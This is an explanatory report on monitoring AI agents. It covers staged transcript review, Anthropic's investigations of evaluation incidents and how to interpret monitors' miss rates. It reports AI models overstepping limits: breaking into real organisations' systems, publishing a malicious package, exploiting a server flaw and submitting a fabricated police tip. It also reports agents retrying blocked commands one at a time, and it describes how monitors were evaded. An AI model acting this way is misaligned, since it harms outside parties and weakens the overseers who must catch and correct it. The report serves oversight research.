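A harmful action that gets past the sandbox and the monitor usually still leaves a record in the transcript. Companies that run many agents produce far more transcripts than people can read, so they review them in stages. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how the company reviewed its own staff's use of Claude in April:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 ran as two monitors. One read only the agents' new output, including their reasoning. The other read a sample of actions together with the conversation before them. Each flagged about 1% of what it read.
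2. Further filters removed common kinds of false alarm. For the monitor that read conversations, they discarded 95% of the flags.
3. A summarising tool picked out the most worrying cases that remained, about 30 a week from that monitor.
4. Researchers read about 50 transcripts a week and reported serious cases to colleagues.

If 1% of traffic is flagged and 5% of the flags survive, about one item in 2,000 reaches the summarising tool. Researchers have limited hours, so the share of transcripts a person reads falls as agents do more work, unless the company adds reviewers.

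### What review gains and gives up

Review doesn't delay the agent, so an operator can use a slower, stronger model than most blocking monitors use. The reviewing model can also read the whole session. For request B, which deleted three real customers, the transcript contains the search results that auto mode's classifier doesn't receive. It may also contain a later message from the user asking where a customer has gone.

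Reading the earlier conversation along with each sampled tool call partly makes up for not sampling every call. The monitor that sampled 25% of tool calls from common coding harnesses did this. If ten more such calls follow a harmful one, sampling any of the eleven lets the monitor read about the harmful call, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.75¹¹, or about 96%. At the 0.2% rate for most other traffic, the probability is only about 2%.

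But harm is harder to spot in a long transcript. On a set of 20 difficult attacks, the monitor caught 87%. It caught 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless work came before each attack, and 32% when another 200,000 tokens also came after. Anthropic notes that the last test is less like its real set-up, where the monitor reads a long transcript at many points.

The main drawback is that the harm has already happened. How much this matters depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how soon the review comes. Railway now holds deletions for 48 hours, so a review within that time could still save a database. Request C put an access key on a public notice board, and a fast review lets the company cancel the key before many outsiders read it.

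### The search that missed a fourth incident

Anthropic did a much larger review in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that on 23 July the company began searching 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In the relevant runs, Claude had to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

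By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, covering six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April, about three months before. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusions, which might never have been discovered without the review. But the review came too late to prevent harm. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour.

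The search also missed a January 2026 incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic explained in September that it had used an AI agent to search the many transcripts quickly, and that this search left out a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. The incident was therefore missed because its transcript wasn't searched, rather than because someone read it and wrongly judged it harmless. Staff came across the set in August while gathering transcripts to share with the evaluation group METR. They scanned it and found this fourth incident about seven months after it happened.

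Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, subagent logs and many evaluations unrelated to security. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude read these more closely. This scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

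The first pass checked the form of the transcripts, which suited this search because a run that reaches the internet normally leaves an address in its transcript. But it would discard a transcript in which an agent deleted files on a private network if no such address appeared. The result is therefore reassuring about break-ins over the internet, but much less so about other kinds of harm.

### What a second look changed

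In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had taken the real systems for part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. The researchers reached this view partly by restarting models from chosen points in the transcripts and changing the evidence they saw, which a monitor with seconds to decide cannot do. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the package, hardly changed its behaviour when the researchers made it clearer that it was on the real internet, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

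Anthropic also tested whether its regular after-the-fact monitor, by then running on Claude Opus 4.8, would have caught the first three incidents. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. This is strong evidence for hiding an agent's reasoning from at least one monitor, as auto mode does.

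But the reasoning helped in another case, in which an internal research model broke into a company's application and later wrote that the target was real. The monitor flagged that incident, though probably only because the model had described the harm. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's. Each monitor would probably have missed an incident that the other caught, which is a good reason to use both.

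### The classifier that ends the task

Before the summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In August it added a classifier that checks running evaluations for attempts to escape the test environment, aggressive probing of the environment's limits, and unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects one of these, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

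Auto mode lets an agent try another approach after a block. Ending the task instead is stricter, and it makes sense in an evaluation, where a false alarm wastes one test run and no user is waiting for the result. It also prevents repeated attempts, which would make an eventual miss more likely.

Anthropic runs a similar classifier in its higher-risk training environments. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so a model that lost reward each time the classifier caught it might learn to avoid detection. Anthropic modified this version to avoid creating that incentive.

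A monitor also needs to know what the exercise permits. None of the prompts in the four incidents specified which systems Claude could attack. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to state the permitted targets and actions in every prompt, and to give the same information to a monitor that can end the run. They should also write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second may be false and does not forbid access.

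Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the incidents. But it built them in response to those incidents, so they could perform considerably worse on a kind of escape that nobody has yet described.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A classifier that looks for unexpected web access can miss problems in evaluations that give the agent access on purpose. In one such evaluation, on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that it came to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site with a form for tips.

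Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, but the site contained no description of the killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

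The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after Claude sent it, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

The transcript contained enough to show that the tip was false, since Claude had no source for what it wrote, but a reviewer would have needed to look for that kind of problem. Claude had sent an ordinary form to a site its task had led it to, and the run looked like a success. A first pass that searched for web addresses would have flagged every run of this task, not just this one, because they all involved web pages. The closer pass would have had to recognise an invented witness statement, but Anthropic's summer searches were for break-ins.

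In October Anthropic disclosed the tip and other unintended actions, including cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and accessed data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considers all of these much less severe than the summer's break-ins, but it has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

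### How well Anthropic's review has done in tests

The April update gives the fullest results for Anthropic's regular review. The table covers two versions of the monitor that read conversations, an early one that answered without reasoning and a later one that reasoned before answering.

| Test | Caught without reasoning | Caught with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
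| Real internal cases of reckless behaviour or security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Transcripts that staff wrote for an internal attack exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Medium-effort attack strategies from a METR staff member | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| The same person's best strategy | about 0% | about 0% |

The METR staff member spent three weeks looking for weaknesses and developed the attacks mostly against the early version. A determined person could therefore get past the monitor almost every time. Anthropic thought its model was unlikely to find the same weaknesses unaided, and acknowledged that the protection depends significantly on keeping them secret.

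These figures cover only the first stage, and a flag helps little if a later stage discards it. To test the filters, Anthropic placed the five transcripts from its internal exercise in a day's ordinary traffic, and the filters kept four. It did not similarly test the filters behind its other monitor, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring how many true cases they then discarded.

The filters also discarded real cases. Claude twice deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster by mistake. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the filters focused on more catastrophic risks. Human reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms when Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments.

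Another weakness was that in April the regular review left out reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and most evaluations, where the summer's incidents turned up. Anthropic did keep logs of most evaluations, which made the later searches possible.

Anthropic argues that the review doesn't need to catch every attack, because a model that attacks once will probably attack again. Its calculation gives a model *n* independent opportunities and a 1/*n* chance of attacking at each, which is the rate that makes exactly one attack most likely. The chance of exactly one attack is then:

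(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance of exactly one attack falls towards 37% as *n* grows, so the chance of either no attacks or at least two rises towards 63%. More than half of that 63% is the chance of no attacks. Of 100 such models, about 37 would never attack, 37 would attack once and 26 would attack more than once. Models that attack are therefore more likely to do so once than several times, and this likelihood increases if attacks are rarer. The calculation doesn't support Anthropic's conclusion, although a model with a strong tendency to attack would give the review several chances to catch it.

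Anthropic left its detailed description of the monitoring system's weaknesses out of the public version of the April update, to keep it out of future search and training data. Outsiders therefore can't check how serious the known weaknesses are. Anthropic does report that the METR staff member found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those it already knew about, and that it has since patched some of the new ones. It rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview, the model assessed in the update, as very low but higher than for its earlier models.

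### Why chance discoveries give no miss rate

Anthropic's July search found three of the four incidents now known, but its miss rate can't be calculated without the total number of harmful runs, including any that nobody has found. The rate is 25% if there were no other incidents, but if another 16 escaped both searches, the July search missed 17 of 20, or 85%. Anthropic would have observed the same results in either case.

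Staff found the fourth incident because they were preparing files for METR, and without that request it might have stayed hidden for longer. The discovery proves that the miss rate was above zero, but gives little indication of its size. It also doesn't show how accurate the search was on the transcripts it covered, since this one wasn't among them.

Comparing two searches can sometimes give an estimate of what both have missed. If one search finds n₁ cases, another finds n₂, and m cases appear in both, the estimated total is:

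N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

For the July search and the wider scan, this gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean that no incident remains hidden if the two searches missed cases independently. But both of Anthropic's searches relied on AI to look for the same kind of event, so they may well miss the same incidents. Anthropic also knew about all four incidents before it began the wider scan, so finding them again was partly a test of whether the scan worked. To measure a miss rate, reviewers need cases whose correct answers they already know, or a random sample of transcripts that people read closely.

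## How to read a reported false-negative rate

The table below gives error rates from tests in which someone had already decided which actions were harmful. Miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode alone range from 5.7% to 81%.

| Monitor | Who measured | What counted as harmful | Sample | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Anthropic | Overeager actions from real sessions | 52 actions | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 real calls |
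| Auto mode | Anthropic | Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 actions | 5.7% | Same 0.4% |
| Auto mode | Anthropic | A clearly dangerous command | 1,053 trials | 11% | Not reported |
| Auto mode | Anthropic, with Apollo Research | Synthetic attacks inserted into real sessions | Not reported | 7% | Not reported |
| Auto mode | Ji and colleagues | Changes to anything outside a vague request | 142 harmful and 111 harmless actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
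| Auto mode with a different classifier model | Wu and colleagues | Tools that secretly delete or overwrite a file | 102 harmful and 102 harmless tasks | 62.7% of tasks ended in harm | 3.9% of tasks |
| Codex Auto-review | Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic overeager actions | Not reported | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Codex Auto-review | Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic prompt injections, all categories | Not reported | 9.8% | Same 0.9% |
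| Codex Auto-review | Trębacz and colleagues | Hard attacks from MonitoringBench | Not reported | 3.9% of runs | Same 0.9% |
| Watcher Live | Apollo Research | Actions of severity 8–10 inserted into real sessions | 1,965 calls of all severities | 7.1% | 0% of calls of severity 1–3 |

### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

Anthropic and Ji et al. tested auto mode in the same spring, so product changes probably explain little of the gap between their false-negative rates of 17% and 81%. Much of the gap comes from which actions each team chose to test.

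Anthropic took its 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it. Overreach that both missed is therefore absent from the set. Such overreach is probably also harder for a classifier to spot, so the 17% false-negative rate may be too low even for Anthropic's own staff. AmPermBench, by contrast, consists mostly of deliberately vague requests.

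An FNR is an average over the harmful actions in a test, so the same monitor can have very different FNRs on different tests. Suppose, using invented rates, that a monitor misses 5% of blatant overreach and 80% of overreach that follows from a vague request. If 16% of the harmful actions in a test are of the vague kind, the FNR is 0.84 × 5% + 0.16 × 80%, or 17%. If 87% are, the FNR is 70%, the rate Ji and colleagues found for the actions that auto mode's classifier judged.

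The two datasets also label actions differently. In Anthropic's set, an action often counts as harmful because the user refused it, while AmPermBench applies a fixed rule. If an agent also deletes a colleague's abandoned branch, that is a violation under the rule even if the employee using the agent wouldn't mind.

The rate also depends on which actions are counted. Anthropic's rate covers only actions that the classifier evaluated, while the 81% includes 51 file edits that never reached it. Retries also affect the count. When auto mode blocked a command to restart several services, the agent often tried to restart them one at a time, so a single disagreement could add several false positives.

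Wu and colleagues, who built Caper, got the 62.7% in the table by counting tasks that ended in harm, so it is not strictly an FNR. They also ran auto mode on SABER, a benchmark of development tasks with a harmful pitfall, and 14.8% of its 682 tasks ended in harm. Although that is slightly lower than 17%, auto mode prevented only about a quarter of the harm, since the same agent did harm in 19.7% of the tasks with no approver. (The comparison is rough, because the two sets of runs used different harnesses.) An agent built on another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, did harm in 52.7% of the tasks with no approver, so a rate of harmful outcomes depends on the agent as well as the monitor. The advantage of such a rate is that it includes actions the monitor never saw and whatever the agent did after a block.

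### Nine misses in 52 actions

Even for the kind of action it covers, 17% is a rough estimate. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52. The Wilson interval is a standard measure of the uncertainty in a proportion, and its limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed proportion (9/52), n is the number of cases (52), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Based on this interval, auto mode might miss anywhere from about 9% to 30% of overeager actions.

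The textbook formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of 7% to 28%. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which works well only for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data. The 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time with 100 cases, and less often with smaller samples. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

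The textbook formula for a confidence interval fails when a monitor misses nothing, because it gives an interval of zero width. Apollo Research reports that Watcher flagged every action of severity 9 or 10, but doesn't report how many there were. The Wilson interval would allow a miss rate of up to 7% if there were 50 such actions, or up to 2% if there were 200.

The 17% may also be an average over several runs, since the first stage's 6.6% is not a whole number of cases out of 52. Repeated runs reduce the effect of the classifier's randomness, but they don't add new actions, and the main uncertainty is which 52 actions were included. The interval of 9% to 30% is only approximate.

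The larger samples give narrower intervals. The interval is 4.4% to 7.3% for the 1,000 synthetic leaks and about 0.3% to 0.5% for the FPR of 0.4%. The interval for leaks doesn't overlap with the one for overeager actions, so auto mode probably misses overeager actions more often than leaks of the kind Anthropic generated.

Some sessions produced several related actions, so Ji and colleagues drew whole prompts at random from their set, recalculated the rates, and repeated this 10,000 times. This gave an interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. Treating the 142 harmful actions as independent would have given 74% to 87%, so the dependence made little difference here. None of these intervals accounts for a different choice of cases, which is why the intervals for 17% and 81% are so far apart.

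### Why most blocks can be false alarms

A monitor with an FPR of 0.4% and an FNR of 17% can still block more harmless actions than harmful ones, because harmless actions are far more common. Suppose an agent performs 100,000 actions and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The monitor catches 83 of the 100 harmful actions and misses 17. It also blocks about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 83 of its roughly 483 blocks, or about one in six, are correct.

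If π is the share of actions that are harmful, the share of blocks that are right is:

π(1 − FNR) / [π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π) × FPR]

This share depends heavily on π, which operators rarely know. The following figures are for 100,000 actions with the same two error rates.

| Harmful actions | Caught | Missed | False blocks | Blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
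| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |

Severely harmful actions may well make up fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the actions agents take. Apollo Research reports that Watcher blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions in day-to-day traffic. If it also catches about 93% of the most severe actions there, as it did in testing, they can't make up much more than 1 in 1,000.

Lowering the FPR raises the share of blocks that are correct much more than lowering the FNR does. In the middle row, halving the FNR would raise that share from 17% to 19%, while halving the FPR would raise it to 29%. How much false alarms matter depends on who receives them. A coding agent usually loses one attempt to a false alarm. A person who receives 483 alerts, 400 of them false, may stop reading them carefully.

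For the same reason, precision figures don't carry over from a test to ordinary use. AgentMonitor, the 2023 system that watched AutoGPT, had a precision of 82% on test data in which 30% of the outputs were bad. If its error rates stayed the same but only 1 output in 1,000 were bad, its precision would be about 1%.

### From one action to a whole session

Users care whether a session ends well, and a session can contain hundreds of actions. If false blocks were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action would give a 55% chance of at least one false block in 200 harmless actions.

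Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, included a denial. False alarms alone would produce that rate in sessions of only 26 harmless calls. Anthropic presents the rate as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", but supporting that claim would require checking how many of the denials were right.

Misses add up in a similar way. If a session contains three harmful actions and the monitor has an independent 17% chance of missing each one, there is a 43% chance that at least one gets through and a 0.5% chance that all three do. The 43% figure matters if a single deletion is enough to cause the harm, while the 0.5% figure matters if the harm needs all three steps or if the first block ends the run.

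Independence is a poor assumption here, because the classifier reads the same user messages each time. If it wrongly treats "clean up the PR" as consent to one destructive command, it will probably accept the next one too. In the extreme case, it misses all three actions in 17% of such sessions and none in the rest. The chance that at least one action gets through is then 17%, down from 43% under independence, but the chance that all three do rises from 0.5% to 17%. The true figures probably lie between those for independence and those for the extreme case, but they can't be calculated from a per-action rate alone.

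Some tests score the whole run rather than each action, as Trębacz and colleagues did on MonitoringBench. If each run had three harmful actions and the misses were independent, Auto-review's miss rate of 3.9% per run would correspond to 34% per action, or 52% if each run had five.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) also scores complete records of an agent's work, and counts an attack as blocked if the monitor stops the agent at or before the injected action. A false alarm on an earlier, harmless step therefore counts as a success. A monitor that blocked 5% of actions at random would be credited with blocking about 66% of attacks that came after 20 harmless steps. It would also stop about 64% of harmless 20-step runs, so a reader who has both rates can recognise the problem.

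### Human approval as a baseline

Whether a 17% false-negative rate is acceptable depends on what the monitor replaces. Most users probably do something between skipping permission checks and carefully reviewing every action, and it is hard to say how many harmful actions they miss.

The most quoted figure is the 93% of Claude Code's permission requests that users accept. This is not a false-negative rate, because most requests are harmless. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% of all requests, and the 7% that users refuse would mostly be actions they disliked for reasons other than harm. A high acceptance rate could result from careless approval or from an agent that rarely proposes harmful actions.

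In Anthropic's study, each of 1,053 paid testers received one dangerous command, so the share who approved it, 86.4%, is a false-negative rate. The published counts also show that 110 of the commands would have passed even if either the tester or auto mode could have refused them, because auto mode alone let 116 through and the testers refused only 6 of those. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that were hard for auto mode's classifier seem to have been hard for people too, so adding a hurried human check to auto mode may achieve little.

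People did much better in another study. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who approved each action separately let through about 40% of this overreach, and a model that reviewed the actions let through about 46%. Participants who set standing rules in advance let through about 60%, mostly because their rules told the agent to ask and they then approved the action.

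The gap between 86% and 40% resembles the gap between 17% and 81%. Yan's participants had good reason to stay alert, because they supervised only 18 actions and more than a third of these were overreach. They also practised on examples first, and the requests described actions in ordinary language. Paid testers working through a coding task met one dangerous command among many routine ones. Neither group was protecting its own data.

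Paying more attention would not always help users catch harmful actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request did not give the user enough information, for instance by showing `python3 setup.py` but not what the script would do.

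Reviewing an agent's code carefully doesn't guarantee reviewing its actions carefully either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The sample wasn't representative, but the result suggests that the "careful reviewer" auto mode is compared with may be rare even among careful programmers.

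Such habits also make the labels in other tests less reliable. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If some of OpenAI's users approved requests without reading them, some of the 0.9% that Auto-review refused may have deserved refusal.

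### Where 6.3% and 2.4% come from

Anthropic compared real sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Some press coverage repeated the figures without explaining which sessions they describe.

The published rates come from Anthropic's own post announcing auto mode as the default. They cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The rates count only harm of severity 7 or more, where 7 is something like deleting rows from a live database.

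Both rates are therefore shares of flagged sessions, and they can differ even if the two modes are equally safe. For example, each mode might have 10,000 sessions, 12 of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 190 manual sessions and 500 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% (12/190) and 2.4% (12/500). Nothing suggests this happened, but ruling it out would require the share of sessions flagged in each mode, and Anthropic gives neither that share nor the number of sessions.

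The groups of users weren't comparable either. Users chose the mode themselves, and they may have chosen auto mode for safer projects. It was a research preview until Anthropic made it generally available on 10 July. Session length probably biases the comparison the other way, because auto mode lets Claude work longer without interruption, and longer sessions offer more chances for harm. The gap per action could therefore be larger than the gap per session.

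The meaning of "manually approved" is also unclear. Many users had rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, so a person may never have reviewed some of the harmful actions in these sessions. If a person did approve a deletion that Claude suggested, the scoring model had to classify it as requested or unrequested. Counting such deletions as unrequested would raise the manual rate. This ambiguity doesn't arise in auto mode, where nobody approves individual actions.

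The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, and the study with paid testers found a difference in the same direction. This is reasonable evidence that auto mode was no worse than manual approval as people used it, but poor evidence that auto mode cut serious harm by more than half. Randomly assigning users to the two modes and reviewing a random sample of sessions from each would give much stronger evidence. Comparing all sessions before and after the default changed on 14 August would also help, because it would at least reduce the effect of users choosing their own mode.

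### What a good evaluation would report

A reader can do most of the calculations above with the number of harmful actions, the number missed, the number of runs per action and the corresponding counts for harmless actions. Trębacz and colleagues report recall to a tenth of a percentage point but give no sample sizes, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate an interval.

Evaluators should report the FNR separately for each severity level, because a single FNR counts a deleted scratch file and a deleted customer database equally. In a test set of 90 minor harmful actions and 10 severe ones, a monitor that misses 10% of each has an FNR of 10%. A monitor that misses 20% of the minor actions and 1% of the severe ones has an FNR of 18%, although it misses only a tenth as many severe actions. Severity scales also differ between companies. Anthropic rates deleting rows from a live database at 7 out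 of 10, while Apollo Research rates destroying live data without recovery at 9. Evaluators should therefore publish their scale with examples, as Apollo does.

AmPermBench is a good example of how to report coverage. Ji and colleagues give one false-negative rate for all harmful actions and another for those the classifier evaluated, so a reader can separate actions the classifier misclassified from those it never received.

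Labelling errors distort the measured FNR most when the monitor is good. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of harmful actions, and 5% of the actions labelled harmful are actually harmless. The monitor correctly allows nearly all of these harmless actions, but each one it allows is counted as a miss. The measured FNR is then about 9.7%, nearly twice the true rate. Similar labelling errors may have raised Auto-review's miss rate in the injection test.

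Errors in the labels can also make a monitor look better than it is. At Apollo, a researcher scored more than 100 attack steps by hand, and the team then developed an automated process to label thousands more with models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Watcher runs on closely related models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna. If the labelling model and the monitor both mistake a harmful action for a harmless one, the test won't count it as a miss. Apollo compared the automated labels with the human ones but doesn't publish how often they agreed.

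Pairing each harmful case with a harmless twin makes it harder for a monitor to score well by being generally strict or lenient. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a guardrail model called TS-Guard blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and also blocked 8.8% of the safe twins. It could not tell them apart, which its false-positive rate alone would not have shown. Qwen3Guard had a false-positive rate of zero on the same tasks because it blocked nothing.

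Finally, a false-negative rate should come from test cases that the developers did not use to tune the monitor. The 7% in the table for Apollo's attacks on auto mode combines attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic and a second set that it had withheld. On the second set, the revised classifier caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the original had caught. If the original missed 12% of that set, the revised classifier would miss roughly 0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%, or 7.8%. That is close to the combined figure, so the improvement does not seem to come only from tuning to the shared attacks.
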